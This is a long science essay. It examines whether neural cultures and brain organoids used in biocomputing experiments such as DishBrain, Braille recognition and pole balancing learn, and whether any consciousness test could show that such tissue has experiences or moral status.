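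In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) placed cortical cells on electrode arrays, using either about 800,000 cells from mouse embryos or about a million human neurons grown from stem cells. Eight electrodes delivered signals about the ball in a simulated game of Pong. The pulses became more frequent as the ball approached the paddle, rising from 4 a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle.

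Every 10 milliseconds, software counted the spikes in two preselected "motor" regions and moved the paddle up or down depending on which region was more active. It also rescaled each region's activity toward a common level, because a culture that was more active on one side would otherwise have driven the paddle to one edge. Apart from that correction, the rule was fixed and involved no machine learning, so any learning had to happen in the cells.

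The random pulses after a miss had twice the voltage of the ordinary signals about the ball, while a hit produced the same short burst at all eight electrodes. The designers relied on the neurons preferring predictable surroundings, an idea that comes from a theory called the free energy principle. If the theory holds for a cell culture, the neurons should drift away from activity that leads to random pulses, without needing a reward in the usual sense.

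The team compared the cultures with three controls over 399 sessions:

- arrays that contained nutrient fluid but no cells;
- living cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals about the ball;
- a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle.

The empty arrays were an important control because the team had found during pilot work that its method for ignoring the system's own pulses was failing. If the equipment recorded its own pulses as spikes, it could appear to play well with no living cells in the dish.

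Kagan and colleagues scored play mainly by rally length, the average number of hits before a miss, and compared the first 5 minutes of each session with the next 15. Only the cultures that received signals about the ball improved significantly, and in the later period both the mouse and the human cultures had longer average rallies than every control. The human cultures had started out worse than the empty arrays and the random simulation, so part of their improvement only closed that gap.

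The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because the paper reports it mainly through test statistics (t = 10.44 for the human cultures and 6.15 for the mouse cultures), which indicate how reliable a difference is, not how big. The paper counts anything over three hits in a row as a "long rally", which gives some idea of the standard of play. Its results for long rallies are inconsistent. According to the main text, the human cultures ended up significantly ahead of the random simulation only, but according to a figure caption they beat all three controls.

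A follow-up experiment varied the feedback over another 486 sessions. Some cultures received the usual feedback, while others received silence instead of the random pulses and no burst after a hit. In a third condition, the ball kept bouncing after a miss, so nothing the culture did affected the signals it received. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved, which suggests that signals about the ball were not enough by themselves to produce improvement.

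A weakness of the follow-up is that the three conditions also differed in the amount and kind of stimulation the neurons received. Bursts and random pulses may change how neurons fire regardless of what the culture did beforehand. An obvious check would be to replay to one culture the exact stimulation another received during its game. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the stimulation differed, call their conclusions on this point tentative, and recommend experiments that separate the stimulation from the game. There is some evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that stimulation just made the paddle move more. The random simulation moved the paddle more than any culture did and scored no better than the other controls.

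The experiment provides reasonable evidence that the cells adapted within a session, but little evidence of lasting memory, one of the features that would make Hyun more concerned. The cultures did not reliably keep their improvement from one session to the next. Tara Spires-Jones, commenting for the Science Media Centre, found the results unsurprising and described them as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

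### The dispute over the word "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues proposed that the cultures met a formal definition of sentience: being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. This definition does not refer to feeling. Adaptive noise-cancelling headphones, which sample the surrounding sound and keep adjusting their filter, arguably meet it. The experiment did not measure whether anything felt good or bad to the cultures. The random pulses worked as a training signal, but this does not show that the neurons found them unpleasant, because the theory behind the training concerns how predictable the pulses are.

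Thirty scientists objected in the same journal the following March. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) called the negative reaction among scientists legitimate and challenged the paper's central claim, that a layer of neurons had displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". According to the letter's declaration, two of the thirty wrote it and the others signed after commenting on the manuscript.

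Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had used the word "sentience" to make the idea itself more modest, not to exaggerate what the cultures can do. They explained that in work on the free energy principle, "surprise" is a measure of information and a "belief" is a probability distribution, and neither implies a mind. They had also added an explicit definition of sentience to the published version after comments on an earlier draft. They denied overselling the work to attract media attention.

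They conceded that their introduction had left out earlier studies that the critics identified. They also accepted that the field needs shared definitions, and suggested that papers include glossaries as a first step. They agreed that misunderstandings should not drive the ethical debate, but did not concede that "sentience" had been the wrong word. The critics conceded less, though according to the reply they accept that how to define intelligent behavior and sentience is an important question. In the abstract of their letter, they criticize the interpretation of the experiment but do not allege that the recordings were wrong.

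The critics have the stronger argument about the word. A technical definition inside a paper does not stop people who see only the title from being misled, and most people who heard about DishBrain probably saw only a headline. A post on Uppsala University's The Ethics Blog points out that the researchers did not intend the meaning that attracted so much attention.

If "sentience" in the title meant only adaptive responsiveness, as Kagan and colleagues say in their defense, then the paper offers no evidence that the cultures can suffer or enjoy anything, and nobody should cite it as if it did. The paper also doesn't support advertising that relies on the everyday meaning of the word.

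### Organoids, and the software that reads them

DishBrain is unusual because its decoding rule was fixed. In most of the organoid experiments, a learning algorithm decodes the tissue's activity, so a rising score could reflect learning by the algorithm rather than by the tissue.

The Braille study of October 2026 is the clearest case, because its authors did not set out to show learning in the tissue at all. Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026), in *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, used human forebrain organoids about half a millimeter across, which FinalSpark keeps on arrays with eight electrodes per organoid. The procedure had four steps:

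1. A robotic arm slid a touch sensor across each of the 26 letters at five depths, ten times each, which gave 1,300 recordings.
2. Software divided each recording into eight regions and converted the activity in each region into electrical pulses for one electrode. Stronger contact, for example, produced more pulses.
3. The electrodes stimulated the organoid and then counted its spikes for half a second.
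4. A conventional classification program learned to match the spike counts to the letters.

With one organoid, the program identified the right letter about 61 percent of the time, compared with under 4 percent by guessing. Combining the responses of three organoids raised accuracy to 83 percent. But the same kind of program reached 82 percent when the team gave it the stimulation pattern directly, without an organoid. The pulses already contained nearly all the information needed to identify the letter, and the organoids passed most of it on.

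Liu and colleagues argue that the organoids nevertheless contributed something, because the three-organoid system coped better when the researchers corrupted half of the channels:

| Disturbance | Program reading the stimulation pattern | Program reading three organoids |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 83% |
| Random errors, bell-curve distribution | 55% | 83% |
| Random errors, uniform distribution | 67% | 82% |
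| Missing values | 59% | 72% |
| Extreme values | 65% | 68% |

The gap is large for random errors and small for extreme values. However, the researchers added the disturbance to the organoids' spike counts after the tissue had responded, so the tissue did not filter it out. The advantage may come simply from having three slightly different responses to the same letter, which makes an error in one matter less. Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation but did not compare the organoids with a digital system that had the same redundancy.

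The experiment was an open loop, so the organoids received no feedback on whether the program had guessed correctly. Liu told Ferreira (2026), in *Computers Made of Human Brain Tissue Identify Braille Letters In Breakthrough*, that her team had not set out to prove that organoids could read Braille as people do. Judging by the paper, only the classification program learned to recognize letters.

Brainoware's speech task has a similar design, known as reservoir computing, in which researchers train only the software that reads the tissue. According to Liu and colleagues, the features of each sound determined which electrodes delivered pulses and how strong they were, and the system steadily improved at decoding Japanese vowels. Training the software could explain some of that improvement. But in a control experiment by Guo's group, organoids did not improve when given a drug that blocks lasting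 changes at the connections between neurons. This suggests that repeated stimulation also changed the tissue. It does not show that the tissue was aiming at a correct answer, since Brainoware was also an open loop.

### Changes in the tissue

A Tokyo experiment provides better evidence of change in the tissue itself. *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish* (Starr, 2026) reports that Yoshiho Ikeuchi's team placed one, two or three human organoids on each chip and left them for more than two weeks to grow connections. Every day for the next two weeks, the researchers stimulated two locations 100 times each and recorded the response elsewhere on the chip. They then tested whether a machine-learning program could identify the stimulated location from the response.

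The team deliberately chose locations whose effects were hard to tell apart, so at first the program was right about half the time, no better than chance. Its accuracy stayed near that level with single organoids and pairs. In networks of three, where the team stimulated two organoids and recorded from the third, the responses became easier to distinguish, faster and more stable. Unstimulated three-organoid networks did not change in the same way.

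The program was learning here too, but it analyzed all the groups, so the difference between trained and untrained networks of three is good evidence that stimulation altered the tissue. The comparison with pairs is harder to interpret because the groups differed in layout as well as number. In a pair, both signals started in the same organoid, while in a group of three they started in separate ones. The benefit may depend on having separate sources rather than a third organoid.

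That would fit the team's own interpretation that the network's modular organization made the change possible. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025), a review that Kagan co-wrote, also includes modular organization among the features that networks need in order to learn. But the Tokyo organoids had no task. They became better at relaying a difference between two inputs, which is very different from pursuing a goal.

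Earlier work on connected organoids bears on how many subjects the example device might contain. Osaki, Duenki and colleagues (2024), in *Complex activity and short-term plasticity of human cerebral organoids*, found that organoids joined by bundles of nerve fibers had stronger and more complex rhythms than single or fused ones. When the researchers suppressed activity in the bundles, coordinated bursts became much rarer, while isolated, unsynchronized spikes increased. This dependence on the links counts against treating such organoids as wholly independent units, but it does not establish that they share an experience or have any. The result also may not hold for organoids that communicate through wires.

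The pole-balancing task is the organoid experiment closest to what the example device does. In 2024, a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, connected cortical organoids in a closed loop to a simulated cart with a pole hinged to its top. Electrical pulses represented the angle of the pole, and the organoid's activity pushed the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The organoids came from mouse cells, which is easy to miss in coverage of "brain organoids".

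Between attempts, some organoids received training pulses chosen by a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which tries different actions and comes to favor the ones that score well. In other conditions, the pulses were random or absent. Most organoids did best with the algorithm's pulses. Random pulses served as a control, so the result is hard to attribute to stimulation alone, an explanation that DishBrain's controls did not fully exclude.

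Even so, both the algorithm and the tissue learned. The algorithm tracked the score and identified which pulses tended to improve it. If each pulse altered the organoid in some arbitrary way, the algorithm could improve performance by repeating the helpful pulses and dropping the rest, even if nothing in the organoid represented the goal. A dog breeder can similarly produce faster dogs that have no interest in speed. The experiment shows that someone can shape organoid tissue to perform better at a task. A company that rented out the example device could honestly advertise that the device learns, but customers would need to know how much of the learning was done by the algorithm.

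### A pain pathway in a dish

None of these experiments was designed to produce anything like suffering. An assembloid that Pașca's group at Stanford described in 2025 seems more worrying because it models the pathway that carries signals about injury to the human brain. The group built it by joining four kinds of organoid, which represented the sensory neurons that detect harmful stimuli, the spinal cord, the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) and the cortex.

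When the researchers exposed the sensory neurons to an irritating chemical, the parts of the assembloid responded in a coordinated way. They then studied a channel protein that sensory neurons need to signal injury. People who lack this protein cannot feel pain, and in assembloids without it, the parts no longer fired in sync. A variant of the protein that causes extreme pain in people made the parts fire together too strongly.

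Scientists distinguish pain, which is an experience, from nociception, which is the detection and transmission of signals about harm. The International Association for the Study of Pain holds that nobody can infer pain from activity in sensory neurons alone, so the experiment does not show that the second assembloid was in more pain than the first. Under general anesthesia, for instance, a surgeon's incision still sets off signals in a patient's sensory nerves, although the patient normally feels nothing. People can also feel phantom pain in a missing limb, even though that limb cannot be injured.

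The experiments with the channel protein do not show whether the cultures feel anything. The protein acts at the start of the pathway, so altering it would change the signals further along even if nothing felt them.

The assembloid also lacks much of what seems to make pain unpleasant. Some patients with damage to particular brain regions report that they feel pain but do not mind it, which suggests that the unpleasantness depends on more than the relay of signals to the cortex. Pașca's assembloid includes cortical tissue, but not the organized regions a whole brain uses to respond to injury.

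These are reasons to think the assembloid probably does not suffer, but they do not prove it. If a future organoid could have experiences, a working pain pathway would give it one more way to have bad ones. The example device is less worrying than the assembloid in this respect, because it consists only of cortical tissue and has no sensory neurons to signal an injury.

### Organoids that last for years

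The cells in Arlotta's long-lived organoids went on maturing for years. This makes it harder to dismiss the moral question, at least permanently, on the grounds people sometimes give, that organoids are too immature to feel anything. Tangermann (2026), in *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter*, reports that her team grew 34 organoids for the study and sequenced their RNA, which reveals which genes are active, every six months over five years. The previous survival record, from 2021, was 694 days.

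However, a cell's age does not show how mature a mind is. A five-year-old's brain has had five years of sights, sounds and movement, and a body to feel and control. The organoids had none of that, and a study of gene activity cannot show whether they could learn a task or have an experience. Researchers have also compared the electrical rhythms of younger organoids with those of premature infants, which has similar difficulties.

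No published experiment has yet put organoids several years old in a closed loop. There is no obvious obstacle to doing so if the tissue stays healthy on an array, and companies have a commercial motive to try, because customers would prefer hardware that lasts longer than a few months. Any assurance based on the short life of today's tissue may therefore not hold in the future.

### Does learning imply moral status?

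There are several good counterexamples to the claim that anything that learns must have some kind of experience. So even if we generously assume that an organoid in a closed loop learned a task without any help from the software, its learning would not be enough to show that it has experience and therefore moral status.

Boyd and Lipshitz's point about ordinary computers solving problems applies to learning too. Scientific American's report on DishBrain noted that DeepMind's algorithms had mastered Pong years before and moved on to much harder games. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* later compared DishBrain cultures directly with such software.

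The argument is still doubtful if it is limited to living cells. Slime molds are alive but have no neurons, and the blog post *Learning and Feeling* discusses them in connection with the origins of learning. A slime mold that at first hesitates to cross a bitter but harmless substance will cross it more readily after repeated exposure. The human immune system also learns to recognize a virus and responds faster the next time, yet people don't generally suppose that its cells experience the infection.

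Experiments on rats' spinal cords challenge even the reply that neurons are special. In this work, which began decades ago, researchers cut the cord so that its lower part had no connection to the brain, then shocked a hind leg whenever it dropped. Over time, the leg stayed raised. Other rats received shocks at the same times whatever the leg did, and they did not learn to hold it up. This is closed-loop learning in neural tissue, shown with the kind of control condition that DishBrain lacked, and most scientists would say that the rat felt nothing below the cut.

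Nobody can disprove that the severed spinal cord had experiences of its own, or that slime molds do, but anyone who believes this because of learning alone should be prepared to extend moral status very widely, perhaps to spam filters. People who find that unacceptable need to base moral status on something more than learning.

The argument is more plausible if it is limited to certain kinds of learning, which may go along with awareness even if learning in general does not. In some studies, people learned to blink at a tone that came just before a puff of air whether or not they noticed the connection. When a short gap separated the tone from the puff, only those who noticed the connection learned to blink. Researchers dispute this finding. If it holds up, it would be worth knowing which kind of learning an organoid shows. But the people in these studies were already conscious, so the result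 may not apply to tissue in a dish.

An inability to learn does not show a lack of moral status either. A person with severe amnesia who cannot retain anything new can still be in agony. So the Braille organoids' failure to learn is not a reason to think they have less moral status than the example device, and a company could not rule out suffering in its tissue by showing that nobody had managed to train it.

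## Tests for consciousness: what they can and cannot show about neural tissue in a dish

Because learning is a poor guide to experience, several groups have proposed looking for signs of consciousness in the tissue's electrical activity. Researchers developed nearly all of the relevant tests on people and checked them against what those people said about their experience. Most of the difficulties in using these tests on tissue in a dish arise because the tissue can't report what, if anything, it experiences.

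### Why the usual evidence is missing

A doctor who wants to know whether a patient is conscious usually starts by talking to them. If the patient doesn't answer, the doctor looks for simpler responses, such as blinking or pulling away from something painful. Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* points out that organoids can do neither.

Behavioral tests can miss consciousness even in people. Some patients in a coma or vegetative state have shown activity in motor areas of the brain when researchers asked them to think about walking. Brain scans made up for the missing behavior, but the patients still had to understand the request. An organoid has never learned a language, so this method would not work on one even with a better scanner.

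Laboratory research on consciousness depends on reports as well. Much of it looks for neural correlates of consciousness, now defined as the minimal neural mechanisms that are together sufficient for a particular experience. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed looking for these correlates in 1990. As *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* explains, researchers have mostly used a contrastive method. They present the same stimulus many times, use the person's answers to sort the recordings by whether the person noticed it, and compare brain activity between the two groups. An organoid can't give answers, so researchers can't sort its recordings this way, and nobody knows whether any of them accompany an experience.

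Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) say in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* that new tests are urgently needed, including for organoids, and that most existing ones are of limited use. One way to validate a test is to extend it gradually from healthy adults to patients, infants and animals, checking at each stage whether it agrees with other evidence. Organoids are hard to add as a last stage because, although their cells are human, they lack the body, senses and history that all the earlier groups share.

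### What the main theories require

Organoids cannot report experiences, but researchers can start from a theory of consciousness and check whether the tissue has what the theory requires. *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* (Owen, Huang and Duclos, 2023) does this with global neuronal workspace theory, integrated information theory and the temporal circuit hypothesis.

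Brains process a great deal of information without awareness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene helped develop, information becomes conscious when it enters a network that makes it available to many specialized systems at once, such as those for memory, speech and planning. In people, this appears as a sudden burst of activity across distant brain areas, called ignition, roughly a third of a second after a stimulus. A stimulus that is too faint activates sensory areas, but the activity dies out there.

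Present organoids almost certainly have no global workspace. Lavazza's reason was that they are too small for long-range connections, but size may be the wrong reason. A mouse's brain is under two centimeters long, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe their account of consciousness as purely computational, which would make the length of the connections incidental.

A better reason is that a cortical organoid has no separate systems for seeing, remembering and planning, so a workspace would have nothing to connect. This reason will weaken as laboratories join different kinds of organoid. The example device links a hundred pieces of the same kind of tissue, so it would gain less than its size suggests.

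The temporal circuit hypothesis comes from brain scans of people who were awake, under anesthesia or unresponsive after an injury. In conscious people, activity cycles through a series of large networks in a fairly regular order. The default mode network, which is active when people are absorbed in their own thoughts, is at the opposite end of the cycle from the dorsal attention network, which is active when they attend to their surroundings. In unconscious people, activity reaches these two networks much less often.

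Organoids have neither network, so a strict reading of the hypothesis excludes them, along with insects. On a looser reading, only the alternation between inward and outward attention matters. This reading is hard to apply to tissue with no surroundings to attend to, although a closed loop gives the example device something like surroundings.

Local theories require much less. The neurobiologist Semir Zeki proposed that separate areas of the visual brain each produce a "microconsciousness", such as one of color or one of motion. Part of his evidence comes from people who can still experience fast movement after losing their primary visual cortex. Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory similarly holds that a sensory area produces experience when its later stages send signals back to its earlier ones, even if the rest of the brain never gets the information.

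Organoids already contain neurons that excite one another in loops. If such loops were enough for consciousness, present organoids would be conscious, and flat cultures like DishBrain probably would be too. But the evidence for theories that tie consciousness to local activity comes from people whose brains were otherwise working. It suggests at most that an experience can arise in a small area of an awake person's brain, and it does not show that the same area would experience anything alone in a dish.

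*Could Consciousness Begin Deep In The Brain?* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports Marshall Devor and Mark Baron's hypothesis that the basic capacity to feel lies in the brainstem and that the cortex supplies most of the information. They point out that extensive damage to the cortex usually leaves pain intact, while damage to particular brainstem regions consistently causes coma. If they are right, the example device could not feel anything, however many cortical organoids the company added. Kathuria's brainstem organoids, which attract much less concern, would contain the relevant kind of tissue.

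The evidence from coma also fits the ordinary view that the brainstem only keeps the cortex awake, just as a computer needs a working power switch even though the switch does none of the computing. The evidence from pain is harder to explain that way. Devor and Baron do not claim to have established a mechanism.

These disagreements matter for any confident claim about a particular piece of tissue. In KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026), the bioethicist Alta Charo says that Pașca's pain assembloid lacks the circuitry to feel pain. She is probably right, and most of the theories above would support her conclusion, though for different reasons. A supporter of a local theory might disagree.

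### Integrated information in a system of two parts

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory compares the information in a whole system with the information in its parts. A system of two units, A and B, can illustrate the comparison. Each unit is either on or off, and both update once a second.

1. Suppose each unit copies the other's previous state. If A is now on and B is off, then a second ago A was off and B was on. The present state picks out one of four possible earlier states, which amounts to two bits of information about the system's past.
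2. Now consider each unit alone. A's present state depends entirely on what B was doing, so it gives no information about what A was doing. The same goes for B. Separately, the parts carry zero bits about their own pasts.
3. The whole carries two bits more than its parts. This surplus is the integrated information, written Φ (phi).
4. Suppose instead that each unit copies its own previous state. The whole still carries two bits, but each unit now carries one bit by itself, so Φ is zero.

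This is roughly the measure in an early version of the theory. Later versions use more complicated measures but still compare the whole with its parts.

The neurons in an organoid influence one another, so its Φ is presumably above zero, and under the theory it would then have at least a trace of experience. The first pair of units would have a trace too, which many critics consider absurd. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted the implication and kept the theory. Someone who agrees with him can usefully ask how much integrated information an organoid has.

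Nobody can currently answer that question. To calculate Φ, researchers must find the division of the system that loses the least information. A system of n units can be split into two groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is 511 ways for 10 units and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100. The example device has five million cells. Researchers would also need to know how the units affect one another, but they can observe only a small fraction of the units. In UC Santa Barbara's *What the Tiny Cluster of Brain Cells in My Lab Are Telling Me*, a scientist describes placing an organoid of nearly a million neurons on more than 26,000 electrodes, which detected a few hundred of the neurons.

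### The perturbational complexity index

The perturbational complexity index is a practical substitute that needs no list of connections. In outline, the procedure that Boly (2026), in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand but require different types of explanations*, describes runs as follows:

1. A coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse to the cortex.
2. Electrodes across the scalp record the response.
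3. Software builds a table with a row for each location in the brain and a column for each moment. It enters a one where the response stands out from the background and a zero everywhere else.
4. A compression program, similar to those that shrink computer files, looks for repetition in the table.
5. The software adjusts the compressed length for the proportion of ones and zeros, which gives the index.

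If every area responds in the same way, one row describes all of them and the table compresses well. If only the area under the coil responds, the table is nearly all zeros and also compresses well. It compresses poorly only when many areas respond in different ways.

The index performs well in people. Complex responses appear during wakefulness, and also during dreams in REM sleep or under ketamine, when a person may be conscious but unresponsive. In a 2016 study of 150 people who could describe their experience, at the time or after waking, a cut-off of 0.31 separated every conscious state from every unconscious one. It also identified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients. *Organoids: a systematic review of ethical issues* found that writers on organoid ethics often suggest the index as a screening tool, and these results help to explain why.

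The cut-off itself probably can't be applied to organoids. It depends on the equipment as well as the brain, because each scalp electrode picks up the combined activity of very many neurons, while a contact under an organoid picks up a few cells. The same tissue might score 0.2 on one array and 0.5 on another, and no one would know what either score meant.

To find a cut-off for organoids the way they found 0.31, researchers would have to compare scores from organoids known to be conscious with scores from organoids known not to be. They have no organoids known to be conscious and, strictly speaking, can't be certain that any organoid is not.

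A high score on the index might not indicate consciousness in isolated cortex. In people, complexity and consciousness may go together because both depend on a healthy, awake cortex inside a working brain. In 2018, researchers reported that they had computed a version of the index in slices of ferret cortex, and that it rose when drugs moved the slices from a slow, sleep-like rhythm toward a more wakeful pattern. The method can therefore detect changes in the activity of isolated tissue, but hardly anyone would say that the slices became conscious.

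A more modest use seems reasonable, in which a laboratory measures its own organoids repeatedly with the same equipment and watches for changes. If the example device scored much higher after the company linked its organoids, the links would have made its responses more complex, and that would be a reason to investigate further.

### The comparison with premature babies

The best-known claim that organoids resemble developing brains comes from Alysson Muotri's laboratory in San Diego. In 2019 Trujillo and colleagues reported that cortical organoids produced regular oscillations and bursts of synchronized activity, which became more varied over several months. *Building a Human Brain for Research* describes these events as comparable to those in preterm babies. Lavazza (2021) writes in *‘Consciousnessoids’* that by ten months the activity resembled the EEG (electrical activity recorded from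 the scalp) of some preterm babies.

To make the comparison, Trujillo and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to estimate a premature baby's age from features of the EEG, such as the length of the quiet periods between bursts. They then gave it the corresponding features of the organoid recordings. The model's estimates rose with the organoids' real age, which suggests that some aspects of network activity develop similarly in organoids and premature babies.

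However, the model compared only a few summary features, and two recordings can share those while differing in almost everything else. An infant's EEG comes through the skull from a whole cortex with working connections to eyes, ears and a body, while the organoid recordings came from electrodes directly under a few millimeters of tissue that had never received a signal from a sense organ.

Even a perfect match with a preterm infant's brain activity would not have settled much, because some researchers doubt that such activity is complex enough to count as conscious. Muotri said in the Jamaica Observer's *Human-like neural activity detected in lab grown mini brains* (2019) that he suspected the organoids were at too early a stage to be conscious, but that he had "no evidence either way".

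He also said the organoids stopped developing at around nine or ten months, perhaps because they lacked blood vessels or sensory input. Arlotta's longer-lived organoids suggest this was not a fixed limit. Repeating the comparison using older tissue would be more interesting than the original, though it would have the same weaknesses.

### Testing tissue with sequences of pulses

In November 2026, Dehaene and Lucia Melloni, a neuroscientist at Ruhr University Bochum, published a proposal in the journal Neuron for testing organoids more systematically. Weiler (2026) reports in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* that Melloni does not think present organoids are conscious, but she thinks future ones could conceivably be and wants to have tests ready. *Научат думать?*, a Russian press report from 5-tv.ru, describes a series of eight tests of varying complexity that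 use electrical pulses in place of the sounds researchers play to people.

The tests build on an experiment called the local-global paradigm, which separates two kinds of surprise. Someone who hears "ba ba ba ba bu" notices that the last syllable differs from the others. If that sequence repeats many times, the listener comes to expect the "bu" and is surprised to hear "ba ba ba ba ba" instead.

For an organoid, A could be a pulse at one electrode and B a pulse at another. The experimenter runs two blocks of sequences. AAAAB is common and AAAAA rare in the first, and the frequencies are reversed in the second.

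| Common sequence in the block | Sequence delivered | Does the last pulse differ from the four before it? | Does it break the block's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAAB | AAAAB | Yes | No |
| AAAAB | AAAAA | No | Yes |
| AAAAA | AAAAA | No | No |
| AAAAA | AAAAB | Yes | Yes |

A stronger response to B than to the fifth A would be a local effect. Very simple tissue could produce one, because neurons that have just fired four times may be less responsive, while B reaches neurons that have not just fired. The informative comparison is between the two rows in which the tissue receives AAAAA. A difference between the blocks in the response to the last pulse would be a global effect. Since the five pulses are identical in both rows, the tissue must then have kept a trace of what came before.

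In a 2009 study by Dehaene and others, healthy volunteers' brains showed a late response to a broken rule only if the volunteers were paying attention and had noticed the rule. The response to a local change persisted when they were distracted, and it also appeared in unresponsive patients. This contrast made the late response look like a sign of consciousness. But a later group detected responses to broken rules in some comatose patients. Dehaene and colleagues replied that those patients' brains might have been tracking simpler statistics, such as how often each sound occurred. Researchers would have to rule out the same explanation in an organoid.

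One of the most important measurements in the new proposal is the tissue's response when an expected pulse is omitted. Pulses can look like spikes in the recording. If the experimenter delivers AAAA and then nothing, the equipment adds no electrical signal when the next pulse is due, so any activity at that moment comes from the tissue.

A fairly simple neural circuit can pass one version of the test by responding to an omission. In 2007 researchers showed isolated salamander and mouse retinas a regular series of flashes and found that some cells fired when the series stopped, at about the time the next flash was due. A retina is neural tissue, but few people think it is conscious outside the eye.

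UC Santa Cruz (2025) reports that Tal Sharf's group found structured firing in organoids within the first few months of development, without any sensory input. A pulse might set off one of these ready-made sequences, and a burst that happened to occur when the fifth pulse was due would look like an expectation. Varying the gap between pulses would help tell the two apart, because a learned response should shift with the gap and a ready-made burst should not.

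Harder tests would rule out more of these explanations. In 2015 Dehaene and colleagues distinguished five levels of knowledge that a brain can have about a sequence: the timing and order of neighboring items, groups of items that belong together, an item's position, abstract patterns, and nested structures like those in grammar. To test for knowledge of an abstract pattern, an experimenter could train an organoid on AAAAB and then switch to new electrodes, C and D. Tissue that had learned "four the same, then a different one" should soon treat CCCCC as a violation, even though it had never received those pulses during training. Neural fatigue or a simple rhythm would not explain that response.

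### The case against such tests

Passing a test for consciousness would show that the tissue processes information in a way people associate with consciousness. The Brighter Side of News' *As AI systems evolve could they really become conscious?* reports that Hakwan Lau and colleagues, in an analysis in *Neuron*, question whether existing methods can distinguish such processing from experience itself.

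The main theories of consciousness rest on experiments such as visual masking, in which a second image, the mask, follows a first one so quickly that people don't consciously see the first. Researchers compare brain activity with and without the mask and attribute the difference to consciousness. But the mask also makes people worse at identifying the first image and responding to it, so the difference may only reflect how well the brain processed the first image. Lau and colleagues raise the same problem for very faint stimuli and for binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and awareness alternates between them.

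A better comparison would keep performance equal while experience varied. Patients with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex, come close to providing this. They can guess the location of objects well above chance while insisting that they see nothing. With care, researchers can compare these guesses with equally accurate ones made with ordinary sight. But they need patients' reports to know when a patient consciously sees the object, and organoids cannot give such reports.

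The objection applies to the sequence tests. In people, a global effect goes together with noticing the rule, but also with better memory for the sequence and readiness to respond to it. An organoid could have something like the memory without the noticing. A brain signal linked to awareness in people is therefore weaker evidence of awareness in a new kind of tissue than it seems. Lau and colleagues do not claim that organoids are unconscious, and the argument doesn't show that they are.

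In *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, Croxford and Bayne (2024) argue that most present organoids are not plausible candidates for consciousness. They think a theory of consciousness should respect two general conditions: consciousness depends on having a body, and on representations, meaning states that stand for something. A typical organoid receives no signals from sense organs and controls no muscles, so it is hard to see what its activity could represent.

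The argument seems strong for an organoid left alone in an incubator. One possible reply is that people can dream while nearly cut off from their surroundings. But a dreaming person has a body and a lifetime of experience to draw on, so dreams do not show that tissue could have experiences without ever having had either.

Croxford and Bayne's argument is weaker for the example device. They direct it at organoids disconnected from any input and output, so connecting an organoid to build a biocomputer removes much of what makes the argument convincing. Because the device is in a closed loop, its activity could come to represent the state of the task in at least a thin sense, and a simulated body is arguably still a body of some kind. Croxford and Bayne accept that some other kinds of organoid call for caution.

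### How unsettled the theories are

If scientists agreed on a theory of consciousness, they could judge each test by how well it fits that theory. A large experiment shows how far they are from agreement. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) had supporters of the two theories settle beforehand on predictions that could count against each.

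The team showed faces, objects and letters to 256 people for half a second to one and a half seconds, and recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and electrodes inside the skull. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronized for as long as a person saw the image, but the team did not find this. Workspace theory predicted a second ignition in the front of the brain when the image disappeared, and this was mostly absent. Other predictions of each theory held up, so the experiment did not decide between them.

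These predictions were about healthy adults who could describe what they saw, and the recordings were far better than any from an organoid. Neither theory has predictions for tissue in a dish that are as widely agreed on. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a serious theory. In 2023 more than 100 of them signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience.

An essay in The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) traces the impasse to a widely shared assumption in the field that waking life consists of a stream of conscious representations. If that assumption is wrong, the error might affect both sides of the debate over organoids. It might undermine tests that look for a particular represented content, such as an expected pulse, and perhaps also Croxford and Bayne's claim that consciousness depends on representations.

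### What a pass or a fail would justify

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 copies of the example device are conscious, and that 80 percent of conscious devices and 20 percent of unconscious ones pass a test. Then 80 conscious devices and 1,980 unconscious ones pass, so a device that passes has about a 4 percent chance of being conscious. If only 2 percent of unconscious devices passed, that chance would be about 29 percent.

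The value of a pass therefore depends heavily on how often unconscious tissue passes. Nobody can measure that rate for organoids, but results from the retina suggest that it may be high for simple omission tests. It is presumably lower for the abstract patterns. If tissue passed those, we could conclude that it had learned a rule, and we should think it somewhat more likely to be conscious. Each further pass on a similar test would add less evidence, because one simple mechanism could explain them all.

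Anesthetics might make a pass more informative. In people and monkeys, they tend to weaken the global response more than the local one. If they did the same in an organoid, at doses that left its basic activity intact, the organoid would resemble a conscious brain more closely. But the resemblance would still be in processing, so Lau's objection would remain.

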